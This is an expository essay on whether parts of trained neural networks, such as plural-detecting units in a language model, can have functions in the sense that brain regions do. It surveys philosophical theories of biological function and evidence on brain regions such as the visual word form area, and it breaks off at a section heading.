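# Functional explanation in brains and in trained neural networks

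## What a functional explanation is, and why networks are in question

A functional explanation accounts for a part of a system by what the part does for the whole. Neuroscientists routinely explain the brain this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example of how neurobiologists attribute functions: area MT, a small patch of cortex towards the back of the brain, processes motion. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind today's AI, have begun to write in the same way. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) examined a small language model, Pythia-1b, and picked out ten units (artificial neurons) that respond strongly when the subject of a sentence is plural. They think of these units as "plural detectors".

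"MT processes motion" and "this unit detects plural subjects" sound like the same kind of claim, but each can explain either how the system works or why the part is there.

Cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond to edges that cross a tiny patch of the visual field. Cells in the visual area MT combine many such signals and respond to the direction in which a larger pattern moves. Someone who says that MT processes motion may mean only that it plays this role in visual processing. Or they may mean that MT exists because it plays this role, because animals that detected motion well caught more prey and escaped more predators, and so left more offspring.

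After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. According to Yao and colleagues, the ten plural detectors respond at the word "keys", another component carries the signal forward to the point where the verb is due, and eight other units there affect the choice of verb form. This partly answers the how-question, though the researchers do not claim to have the complete mechanism. The why-question remains open, and it is harder to answer because some of the eight units seem to make the correct verb less likely.

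Nobody built plural detectors into the model. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, had already found a "plural unit" in an older kind of language model, trained on Wikipedia text with no special training in grammatical agreement. When they fixed that unit's activity at zero, accuracy on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, roughly what guessing would give. This shows that the unit mattered for such sentences, but it doesn't explain why the network had such a unit.

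The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins treat functional explanations as answers to "why" questions. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they describe such an explanation as connecting a mechanism to what it must do for the organism to survive and reproduce, which shows why the mechanism has this form rather than another. Neuroscience and research on neural networks have both made more progress on "how" questions. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, observe that neuroscientists increasingly succeed in explaining how brains perform their tasks but less often ask why brains work as they do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on networks, which has mostly described the mechanisms that networks learned and said less about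 how and why those mechanisms form.

### Brain regions

The cerebral cortex is a folded sheet of nerve cells, two to four millimetres thick, that covers most of the brain. Each nerve cell, or neuron, receives signals from other neurons through its connections and sends out brief electrical pulses. In neuroscience, a neuron's response to a stimulus usually means a change in the rate of these pulses.

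A brain region is a stretch of tissue that neuroscientists treat as one part, and they use three kinds of evidence to draw its border. The first is the structure of the tissue, since cortex varies from place to place in the density and layering of its cells. The German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann used these differences to map the cortex in 1909, and neuroscientists still use his numbered areas. The second is connections, since neighbouring patches may receive input from different places. The third is what the neurons respond to. In MT, all three agree. Its tissue is unusually rich in myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres; it receives direct input from V1; and most of its cells respond best to motion in a particular direction.

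Other regions of the human brain are less well marked, and researchers identify some of them by their responses alone. Using a comparison called a localizer, they mark out, for example, the cortex that responds more to faces than to other objects. Drawing a border this way already presupposes something about what the region does. Researchers also often take the names of functions from behaviour. Discover Magazine's *What Does Any Part of the Brain Do* reports the view of Sarah Genon and colleagues that neuroscientists have generally started with a behavioural concept, such as speech production, and then looked for its basis in the brain.

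Still, each of these regions lies in about the same place in virtually every normal person, according to *Functionally Specific Cortical Regions in Humans*, a talk abstract from the University of Trento. This regularity needs an explanation, and evolution is the obvious candidate.

### Networks and training

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of many small and similar steps. A unit takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function $\varphi$:

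$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The University of Oxford's *Neural Networks* (2025), a set of lecture slides, shows a toy network with 784 inputs (enough for a 28-by-28-pixel image), two layers of 16 units and ten outputs. Even this network has 13,002 adjustable numbers.

Artificial networks resemble the brain only loosely. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, point out that a real neuron's signal is not a single number, and that it can take 1,000 artificial neurons to simulate one biological neuron. A unit's position within its layer is also arbitrary, so it has no location in the sense that brain area MT does. Swapping two units of a hidden layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change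 what the network computes.

A language model takes in a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer revises. Present-day language models contain layers of ordinary units and attention heads, which move information from one token to another. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the hidden state of each token, each of them a list of numbers. It multiplies the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens in its context to get a score for each, and adds up their values in proportion to the scores. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's example, "We were sitting on the river bank", a high score between "bank" and "river" lets the network distinguish this bank from a financial one. An attention head also carries the plural signal from "keys" to the verb in Pythia-1b. That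 model has 16 layers, each with eight heads and 8,192 units of the kind that Yao and colleagues searched, so the ten plural detectors come from a pool of about 131,000 units.

Engineers choose this layout but not the weights, which start out random. Training sets them. It needs a loss $L$, a number that scores how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and it usually proceeds by gradient descent: for every weight $w$ in the network, a program works out how $L$ would change if $w$ changed slightly, and moves $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers $L$,

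$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times on fresh data.

Two kinds of loss matter here. A prediction loss scores how well the network predicts a missing or upcoming part of its input. For a language model it is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "are", a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. A reconstruction loss scores how well a network reproduces its own input or a given target image. Solinsky and Pakhomov use one to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that recodes a hidden state $h$ as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from that list. The loss is the squared distance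 between $h$ and $\hat h$, $L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$.

Neither formula has a term for plurals or for any unit inside the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly describes networks as grown rather than built, and says that researchers typically do not know how their models perform a given task.

Interpretability, the field that tries to find out how trained networks work, has borrowed freely from neuroscience. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal parts and pathways that produce a network's behaviour. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that leading researchers in this branch have sometimes called their work the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks". The Transmitter's *Trading places* lists borrowed tools, including the study of what single neurons respond to, the comparison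 of activity patterns across whole populations, and ablation, the removal of a part to see what changes. Researchers have also borrowed vocabulary. Lakretz and colleagues described their units for grammatical number as "grandmother cells", the neuroscientist's term for neurons that each stand for one specific thing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) grants that evolved nervous systems and engineered networks differ in major ways, but holds that researchers intervene on both with a similar aim, to link particular components to particular capacities.

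### The argument against functions in networks

Whether the borrowed tools came with a borrowed assumption is the matter in dispute. The case against functional explanation in networks runs as follows.

1. A part of a system has a functional explanation only if some process shaped the part for what it does.
2. Natural selection shaped brain regions in this way.
3. Training on a reconstruction or prediction loss shapes only the network's outputs.
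4. So a network's parts lack functional explanations, and methods that assume such explanations will mislead.

The conclusion about networks does not depend on premise 2, which is included to explain why neuroscientists may make functional claims that interpretability researchers may not. The argument also requires the unstated assumption that only training could have shaped the network's parts. This is false for attention heads in general, since engineers designed them to move information between tokens, but it is much more plausible for what a particular head ends up doing.

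All four steps can be disputed. Premise 1 fits the view that a thing's function is what it, or things of its type, were selected for. This view is attractive in medicine and biology because it allows for malfunction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin may still have the function of secreting it. Other philosophers hold that a part's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the system, whatever its history. On their view, the ten units in Pythia-1b could have a function even if they had arisen by accident.

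Some people dispute premise 2 because they think evolution gave the cortex an ability to learn and left much of the rest to experience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the young cortex to an untrained network and describes only other structures, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, as "hand-coded" by evolution. Specialised regions sit in the same place from person to person, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view but does not settle how much of what a region does was inherited. If learning counts as a kind of selection, as some philosophers would allow, a region could get its function from the individual's own history. But training is a kind of learning too, so it may be hard to allow this for brains and not for networks.

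The two sides can agree on every fact about the training procedure and still disagree about premise 3. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, but gradient descent adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the loss, including the weights that make a unit respond to plurals. The two sides disagree about whether this shapes the unit *for* detecting plurals or only changes it until the outputs are correct. Cao and Yamins cite a result that favours the critics of the premise. Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a network to transmit its input with as little activity as possible, and its units came to respond to edges much as cells in V1 do, though nobody had specified edges. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the demand for low activity constrains the units directly, not just the output.

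The training history of Pythia-1b is harder to interpret. The model handled agreement in 99.0% of test pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and in 94.8% at the end. Meanwhile, the main route for the plural signal moved from one attention head to another, and the set of units needed to control agreement generally shrank. A defender of premise 3 will say that different parts can produce the same outputs, so the outputs cannot explain the parts. A critic will reply that the loss covers all text, not just agreement, and that training went on changing the parts after this one behaviour had settled. Yao and colleagues hypothesize that the early, diffuse circuit served as a scaffold for the later one, but say they have no explanation.

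The warning about methods in step 4 needs separate support, because a researcher who removes a unit and watches the verbs change has assumed nothing about why the unit exists. The methods can still go wrong. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in Pythia-70m, a smaller relative of Pythia-1b, more features respond to plural nouns than affect the verb when altered, so a feature's response to plurals is not enough to show that it has a role in agreement. The Transmitter describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention ties a function to the wrong part of a network, and extends the caution to neuroscientists, who rely on the same kind of inference. If the caution is sound, these methods can also mislead about a brain region that natural selection shaped for its task, so their failures in networks are not evidence for premise 3.

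## What it means for a part to have a function

The argument against functions in networks rests on the premise that a part has a functional explanation only if some process shaped the part for what it does. Whether to accept that premise depends on what a function is, which philosophers of biology have disagreed about for half a century.

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), Justin Garson lists what philosophers commonly want from a theory of function. It should distinguish functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only the breathing is a function. The theory should also make sense of how biologists cite a trait's function to explain why the trait exists. And it should allow for malfunction, so that a broken arm keeps the function it can no longer perform. No theory does all of this without giving a counterintuitive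 answer in some other case.

### Functions as past effects

Biologists give pumping blood as a reason why animals have hearts. But a heart must exist before it can pump, so its own pumping cannot have caused it to exist. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson, 2012) describes how the biologist Francisco Ayala resolved this puzzle in 1970 by looking to earlier members of the same type. For example, honeybees have stingers because earlier stingers protected colonies, so natural selection favoured bees that had them.

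Larry Wright gave the first developed philosophical defence of this idea in 1973. His analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its 1976 wording, has two clauses. The function of X is Z if and only if

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Wright left selection out of his formula so that it would also cover artefacts, but this made it too loose. Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas and knocks out every scientist who comes to mend it. The leak is there because it knocks people out, and knocking people out is a consequence of its being there, but nobody would call this its function. The formula also leaves little room for malfunction, since pumping is not a consequence of having a heart that cannot pump. Wright later added that the consequence must be a "virtue", which for evolved traits means an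 adaptive effect.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander independently repaired the idea by requiring selection. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, summarises the definition from her 1984 book. Roughly, an item A has F as a "proper function" if it meets either of these conditions:

- A is a copy (or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that performed F, partly thanks to the properties that A has inherited from them, and A exists because they performed it.
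- A is the product of a device that has F as a proper function and that normally brings F about by producing something like A.

An item's functions under the second condition are "derived", and they can be new. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains this with Millikan's example of the dance by which a honeybee directs others to nectar. The mechanism that produces the dances has the function of sending bees to wherever the nectar is. If the nectar is to the southeast, today's dance has the function of sending them southeast, even if no bee has danced exactly this dance before.

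Neander's 1991 definition is narrower and applies to physiology. An organ's proper function is whatever organs of its type did that both helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the organ.

On either definition, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise. Both effects are equally old and regular, but animals left more offspring because their hearts pumped, and the noise made no difference. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because disease does not change its ancestry. Millikan considers this the main advantage of a historical theory. She thinks it absurd to ask what present features a broken can opener must share with working ones to be a can opener. A broken can opener built on a wholly new principle might resemble no earlier one and still be a can opener.

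A drawback of this view is that nothing has a function without the right history. Suppose a mutation gives one animal slightly sharper night vision. The trait helps that animal at once, but it has no function until selection has favoured it. In Millikan's own example, molecules in random motion happen to come together as an exact double of you. The double's heart circulates blood just as yours does, but that is not the heart's function, and the double's eyes are not for seeing.

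Many people take this as a refutation. Millikan replies that she is describing what functions are, in the way that a chemist describes water as H₂O, not how people use the word. An intricate and useful organisation is a sign of function, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but it doesn't constitute function. She adds that the sign is infallible in practice, because nothing nearly so intricate has ever come about without a suitable history. Her reply can make the double less worrying, but it doesn't justify inferring functions from the organisation of something whose history is in dispute.

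### Vestiges and recent selection

An emu's wings descend from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, so if any past selection can give a trait a function, the emu's useless wings still have the function of flying. To avoid this conclusion, Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a "modern history" theory in 1994, under which a trait's functions are the effects that explain why natural selection has recently maintained it. Paul Griffiths proposed that the recent period must be long enough for the trait to have begun to regress if it had contributed nothing to fitness. Emu wings then no longer have the function of flying. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) describes ostrich wings as now serving for balance and display. Under the modern history theory, they can have those functions instead of flight, provided that recent selection has maintained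 them for those uses.

Recent selection may not have happened. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, points out that a trait can persist because no variants of it have arisen, or because selection favoured it for some other effect. A working organ would then lose its function merely because there were no variants to select against. This problem may be rarer than it seems, since harmful mutations keep arising and selection that removes them counts as maintenance. Schwartz proposes that a trait also keeps its function through a period without variation if it remains useful. The organ then keeps its function, but function now depends partly on usefulness rather than on selection alone.

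Neander and Alex Rosenberg suggested treating vestiges another way, by dividing a trait's lineage into segments wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops. The emu's wing belongs to a segment without selection for flight.

### Selection without copying

Millikan's first condition covers only things that descend from others by copying, a restriction Garson considers arbitrary. When a rat tries various actions in a cage and settles on pressing the lever that delivers food, it is debatable whether one lever press is a copy of another or whether the rat has kept one disposition and dropped the rest. Connections between nerve cells do not reproduce, yet some last at the expense of others. In such cases an effect of the thing still explains why it is there, and the thing can later fail to produce that effect. Garson argues that anyone who accepts Millikan's theory for these reasons should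 accept a broader one, in which a trait's function is whatever it did that led to its "differential reproduction" (leaving more copies than its rivals) or its "differential retention" (outlasting them) within a population.

Roloff replies that Millikan's theory already covers such cases. If learning has the function of fitting an animal's behaviour to its surroundings, then what the animal learns has a derived function, and no new kind of function is needed. The two theories often attribute functions to the same things, but in Garson's theory a thing's function comes from the competition it has survived, while in Millikan's it can come from the function of whatever produced the thing.

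Retention alone seems too weak a condition for having a function. On a beach where waves grind down the soft rocks, the hard ones last longer because they are hard. Garson excludes this case by requiring a population, by which he means a group whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Scattered rocks do not do this, so hardness is not their function.

Neander then asked him about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones wear down the soft ones as the waves rub them together. These rocks do affect one another. Garson borrows a measure called linkage from the philosopher John Matthewson. For a group of $n$ things,

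$$\text{linkage} = \frac{\text{number of pairs that affect each other}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one have 18 touching pairs out of a possible 45, so their linkage is 0.4. In a newborn rat, by contrast, several nerve cells make contact with a single muscle fibre, and only one contact survives the first two weeks. One contact's success means the failure of all the others, so the linkage is close to 1. Garson considers setting a threshold at 0.5, which would exclude the rocks, but admits that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Alternatively, being a population could be a matter of degree, in which case the rocks' hardness would have at most a very low degree of function.

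Neither option rules out a smaller pile. If two rocks touch side by side and a third rests on both, all three possible pairs are in contact, so the linkage is 1. Garson can't dismiss this group as too small to be a population, because the contacts on the rat's muscle fibre are also few. Linkage alone therefore doesn't separate rocks from living things, and he would need a further condition.

The result also depends on which group one counts. Garson accepts a rough estimate of 0.08 for CA1, a part of the hippocampus with about 250,000 cells of its main type. That is lower than the value for the pile of ten rocks, but he does not see this as a problem because he never claimed that a whole brain region was a population. The relevant group is the set of contacts that compete for the same target. In Garson's view, a new function requires this competition. Some connections grow stronger only because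 the cells at both ends are often active together, which he thinks can at most amplify an existing function.

### An objection to every historical theory

Miguel García-Valdecasas and Terrence Deacon think that all these theories put the effect before the cause. They argue that natural selection is a filter and does no physical work. Before it can let a trait through, organisms must already have done the work of staying alive and reproducing with the trait's help. Selection can preserve a trait that is already useful, but it cannot make a useless trait useful. They add that looking for the source of a function in the past leads to a regress, since earlier hearts must have functioned too.

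García-Valdecasas and Deacon also make two objections about classification. First, the heart's red colour is inherited as reliably as its pumping, so the colour would count as functional under a theory that required only inheritance. Second, such a theory could not distinguish useful traits from neutral or harmful ones. As they acknowledge, these objections affect only "bare" versions of the theory. The objections don't apply to Neander's definition, which requires that the effect caused the selection, because the heart's redness caused none.

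The objection that selected functions do no causal work applies to every version of the theory, but a defender can accept most of it. Selected-effect theorists can agree that what a heart does now explains how blood circulates. Selection history instead explains why hearts are common and what a failing heart ought to be doing. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that functions of this kind can still play a significant part in physiologists' explanations of how bodies operate, although they lack the relevant causal power. The regress also ends, because the earliest hearts had to pump but did not need to have pumping as their function.

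The point about benefit still stands against defining function by past selection. The first animal with a night-vision mutation sees better because of it, and it seems odd that its descendants' eyes have a function that its own lacked. García-Valdecasas and Deacon would define function by the work that currently counters an organism's tendency to fall into disorder. Under this definition, the first mutation has a function if it contributes to such work, even before selection has acted on it.

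### Functions as present contributions

Robert Cummins had already rejected attempts to explain a part's presence by its function. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the example of the contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water from single-celled animals in fresh water. Some marine species have the same sac, although they tend to lose water rather than take in too much. Cummins says the sac is almost certainly present in both for the same reason, even though it does different jobs. He argues that an organism has the sac because its genes specify it, whatever the sac does, and that natural selection can remove bad genetic plans but cannot rewrite them.

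*Functional Analysis and Etiology* defends the opposite view, that a structure's function can help to cause its presence even in evolved systems. This can happen over a long series of mutations. Once a useful variant has spread, many more animals carry it and could have a further mutation that improves it, so past usefulness affects which variants arise as well as which survive. This answers Cummins for complex organs, but the argument is weaker for a structure that a single mutation could produce.

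Cummins uses functions to explain something else, the capacities of the system that contains the part. An assembly line can make a product because each worker can do one simple task and the tasks follow one another in a certain order. Each worker's function on the line is whatever task the explanation cites. More exactly, let $A$ be an analysis of how a system $s$ is able to $\psi$. Relative to $A$, the function of $x$ in $s$ is to $\phi$ if and only if

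- $x$ is capable of $\phi$-ing in $s$, and
- $A$ appropriately and adequately explains how $s$ is able to $\psi$, in part by citing $x$'s capacity to $\phi$.

If $s$ is the circulatory system and $\psi$ is the transport of food, oxygen and wastes, the heart functions as a pump. This would be true of Millikan's accidental double, and it would have been true of the first heart. William Harvey could establish it two centuries before Darwin because it does not depend on the heart's history. This independence from history appeals to neuroscientists in particular, because the evolution of many brain mechanisms is unknown. Garson's example is the long-term change in what the signalling molecules oxytocin and vasopressin are for.

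Cummins's causal-role theory has trouble with malfunction. A heart that can't pump fails the theory's first condition, so the theory implies that pumping is not its function. A causal-role theorist can say that such a heart differs from typical hearts, and that doctors compare it with an analysis of a healthy body. Millikan answers that typicality is the wrong standard, since a mating display may usually fail to attract a mate and still have that function. In her view, Cummins has defined what it is to function *as* something, which is different from having a function. For example, clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, though they have no purpose.

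Cummins himself raises a related worry. The heart's beat helps to explain how the circulatory system makes its throbbing noise, so thumping seems to count as a function of the heart. He answers that an analysis is interesting when it explains a sophisticated capacity mostly by the organisation of parts whose own capacities are much simpler and different in kind. The analysis of the noise explains a sound by other sounds, so calling the thumping a function is strained, though Cummins concedes that the difference between this analysis and a more interesting one is a matter of degree.

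An investigator still has to choose the system and the capacity. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, accepts that a part's functions therefore depend partly on what the investigator wants to explain. For someone studying how blood circulates, the heart is a pump, while for someone studying how doctors detect faulty valves, its sounds matter too. Functions aren't a matter of taste, though, because the investigator chooses which capacity to explain but not which parts contribute to it. For example, the appendix doesn't contribute to circulation, whatever the investigator's interests.

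### Functions from designers

Cummins allows that in artefacts, a part's function can explain why the part is there. The upright pointer on a sundial is there because someone believed that it would cast a shadow and show the time. Suppose instead that the pointer is a fragment of a fallen building that happened to lodge in a mosaic floor. People may still tell the time by it, and their regular use may even give it that function, but the function doesn't explain why it is there. A designed part is there because of its maker's belief about what it will do, so a part that never works can still have a function.

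A theory that bases function on what somebody intended doesn't cover the things a product can come to do that its makers never planned. Cummins mentions complex computers as a case where real and intended function are likely to diverge. A defender can reply that the theory was only about intended functions, but unplanned functions would then need another account.

### The verdicts compared

The table records whether each part has the function named beside it.

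| Part and candidate function | Selected effects | Modern history | Garson's generalized theory | Causal role | Investigator's interests | Designer's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy heart: pumping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a study of circulation | No |
| Healthy heart: thumping | No | No | No | Barely | Yes, in a study of body sounds | No |
| Emu's wing: flight | Yes, unless the lineage is cut | No | Yes, unless the lineage is cut | No | No | No |
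| Diseased heart: pumping | Yes, but it fails | Yes, but it fails | Yes, but it fails | No | No, though it may miss a chosen standard | No |
| First useful mutation: its benefit | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, in a study of that benefit | No |
| Accidental double's heart: pumping | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, in a study of circulation | No |
| Hard rock in a pile of ten: resisting wear | No | No | No, or barely | Barely | Yes, in a study of how the pile lasts | No, unless someone built the pile |

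No column in the table matches ordinary judgement in every case. The historical theories handle the diseased heart well and the first mutation badly, while the causal-role theory does the reverse. Garson and many other defenders of selected effects conclude that biologists use "function" in both senses, which seems right. Doctors need a sense that still applies when a part fails, but Harvey did not need one that depends on the part's ancestry.

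### What each theory would require of a network component

A functional explanation of a part plausibly requires a shaping process if it must explain why the part exists, but it does not require one if it can instead explain how the system works. So the support needed for a claim such as "the function of this unit is to detect plural subjects" depends on the theory of function behind it.

Under Millikan's first condition, the unit must be a copy of earlier items that detected plurals, and it must exist because they detected them. Anyone who claims that the unit meets this condition has to say what copying means in a network. The copy might be the same unit after one more training step, or a unit in a new network that starts from the old network's weights.

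A derived function would come from the training procedure, which would need a function of its own, presumably from the engineers who run it. If the procedure's function is only to lower the loss, the unit has at most the derived function of helping to lower the loss. For the unit to have the function of detecting plurals, the procedure must have the more specific function of fitting parts to whatever regularities the data contain, much as the bee's dance mechanism has the function of fitting each dance to the position of the nectar.

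A modern-history theorist would have to show that detecting plurals explains why the unit kept its weights late in training. The theorist would also have to define "recent" in training steps, and Griffiths's test suggests a period long enough for an idle unit to have lost its response. The definition could matter in practice because the main route for the plural signal in Pythia-1b moved from one attention head to another during training, so a head that once carried the signal might end up as a vestige.

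On Garson's account, the unit or its connections must have lasted at the expense of rivals, and because of the unit's response to plurals rather than something else it did. A procedure that only strengthened whatever was already active would not be enough. Estimating linkage also requires specifying the group of rivals first, and the estimate may differ greatly depending on whether that group is all the units of a layer or only the few that feed the same later component.

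On the causal-role theory, a unit's function does not depend on how the network was trained. To have the function of detecting plurals, a unit in the finished network must be able to detect them, and an adequate account of how the network chooses its verbs must cite that ability. Responding to plurals is therefore not enough, as the features in Pythia-70m showed. If functions also depend on an investigator's interests, anyone who attributes a function must name the capacity under study, and a unit that contributes to two capacities may have a different function in each.

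For the unit to have a function given by a designer, somebody must have put it there to detect plurals. If García-Valdecasas and Deacon's proposal were extended from organisms to networks, the unit would instead have to help keep the network itself in existence, and it is not obvious that lowering the loss does that.

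## Whether natural selection gives brain regions their functions

Premise 2 of the argument against functions in networks is that natural selection shaped brain regions for what they do. The evidence is good for the brain as a whole but much weaker for particular regions.

### The case for selection

Many brain regions are in the same place in nearly everyone, and some have counterparts in other species. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) note in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* that humans and monkeys both have face-selective patches of cortex at predictable locations. If any piece of cortex could take on any task, learning alone should put these patches in different places in each individual. An inherited plan better explains their consistent placement, and natural selection would explain why the plan has lasted.

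Brain tissue also uses a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection should have removed large regions that did nothing useful.

Finally, damage to one part of the brain can cause a specific loss. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) describes a patient, reported by Joseph Jules Dejerine in the 1890s, who could still write but could no longer take in words as wholes and had to read letter by letter. Such a narrow loss suggests that the damaged tissue had its own function.

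In online debates about AI, some people who have studied the brain use similar evidence to argue that brains are easier to interpret than networks, even though real neurons are messier than artificial ones. They point to the substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain, which they describe as a hardwired module that does much the same thing in the same place across people and even species. They add that a brain can't easily move a function elsewhere. A person being observed by a neuroscientist might learn to feel less fear, but could not feel the same amount of fear while shifting the activity to another part of the brain. In a network, by contrast, a function could be anywhere, in several copies or spread across layers, and retraining might move it.

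Critics reply that an artificial network's wiring is fixed too. Training changes only the strength of the connections, yet the same layout can learn very different tasks. Even if the critics are wrong, the argument supports only a claim about stability, and a trait can be stable without having been selected for a function. For example, the fact that everyone has a chin in the same place doesn't show that natural selection favoured chins for anything.

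### By-products and reused parts

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979) accuse their colleagues of dividing organisms into traits and then inventing a use to explain each one, a habit they call the adaptationist programme. A favourite example of theirs is the chin. They think it results from two growing parts of the jaw meeting, and is not really a "thing" with its own evolutionary history.

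Their title refers to St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Wherever two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Anyone who puts a dome on such arches gets spandrels, and the artists at St Mark's used them for mosaics. Each mosaic shows an evangelist above and a man pouring water below, and it fits the spandrel so well that a visitor might think the builders had made the space for it. Something's present use is therefore poor evidence of why it exists, even when it suits that use well.

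Gould and Lewontin also complain that biologists accept adaptive stories without testing them against alternatives. David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests on three occasions, ten days apart, and found that the resident males attacked it most the first time, before any eggs were laid. He reasoned that a rival is a greater threat while paternity is still undecided. But the males may have learned that the bird was a dummy. Barash could have checked by showing other males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid.

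The evidence that individual brain regions were selected has similar gaps. The amount of energy the brain uses shows that the whole organ has been useful enough to keep. It shows the same for a single region only if animals could have lost or shrunk that region without changing the rest. A region that is a by-product of its neighbours, as spandrels are of arches, would persist even if it contributed nothing.

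This doesn't mean that most regions are by-products. Even Gould and Lewontin regard natural selection as the most important mechanism of evolution. And if a by-product becomes useful, selection may later maintain it for its new use, in which case it would have a function on a modern history theory.

*A cultural side effect* describes the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson's massive redeployment hypothesis, that evolution commonly reuses brain circuits for purposes other than those they first served. *From Action to Cognition* calls it possibly the most radical theory of neural reuse. A selected-effects theorist can accept the hypothesis, since selection could maintain one circuit for several effects. But reuse makes functions harder to identify, because a neuroscientist who finds a region active in one task can't infer that this task explains why the region is there, rather than an older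 or more important one.

### Reading and the word form area

The visual word form area, a small region low on the left side of the brain towards the back, responds more strongly to written words than to other images in adults who can read, whatever their writing system. It is in roughly the same place in different readers, and damage to it impairs reading, so it meets two of the usual tests for a selected region. But natural selection can't have produced it for reading. Ghuman and colleagues point out that writing is only about 5,000 years old and that most people could not read until the last few hundred years. Garson adds that literacy doesn't seem to help people have more children.

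The region's position is less exact than group averages suggest. Ghuman and colleagues report considerable variation between individuals and evidence of at least two subdivisions. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the region represents written words specifically or does something more general that reading depends on. Its rough position still needs an explanation.

Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen use their neuronal recycling hypothesis to explain why people who learn to read end up using the same part of the brain for it. On their account, reading needs a "neuronal niche", meaning neural systems "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic" (quoted in *A cultural side effect*). The niche must receive detailed signals from the centre of gaze, because readers look directly at words. It must also respond to the junctions between lines that make up letters,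 and it must connect to the areas that handle language. Few places in the brain meet all these conditions, and they are in much the same position in everyone.

According to *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, the core of the hypothesis as applied to reading is that words compete for cortex and take over areas that would otherwise have specialised in faces or objects. Comparisons of adults who can and cannot read seemed to support this. In better readers, responses to faces were slightly weaker on the left side of the brain and much stronger on the right. But averaging over different people can make neighbouring areas appear to overlap.

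Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, avoided this problem by following the same ten children as they learned to read. At the first scan, the children were about six years old and read zero to seven words a minute. The researchers scanned each child six times, about every two months, from the end of kindergarten through the first year of school, and scanned eight of them again a year later. In the scanner, the children saw words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies while watching for a cartoon character, which kept their attention on the pictures without requiring them to read. By the end of the first school year, they read 33 words a minute on average.

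Responses specific to words appeared in the usual place during the first months of school. Before the children could read, the same spots had been weakly specialised for tools, and they lay close to the areas that responded to faces but were distinct from them. They seemed to keep their earlier preference while acquiring a stronger response to words. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that responses to new categories of image develop in cortex that has not yet specialised much and do not displace established responses. Ten children is a small sample, but the repeated scans let the researchers analyse each child separately, which earlier studies could not do. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* cites another study of schoolchildren, in which areas that had preferred limbs came to respond to words instead, so the older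 idea of competition may still be right for some of the cortex.

Natural selection probably did much to shape the word form area, but not by selecting for reading. Ghuman and colleagues argue that the area's connections to the language system are probably in place at or before birth. They suggest that these connections evolved because people needed to match the sight of moving lips to speech sounds and to name what they saw. If so, the tissue may have a selected function, but it is not the function neuroscientists describe when they say that the area is *for* recognising words. A consistent location and a specific loss after damage are therefore not enough to show that natural selection shaped a region for the job it now does.

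### Changing what the cortex receives

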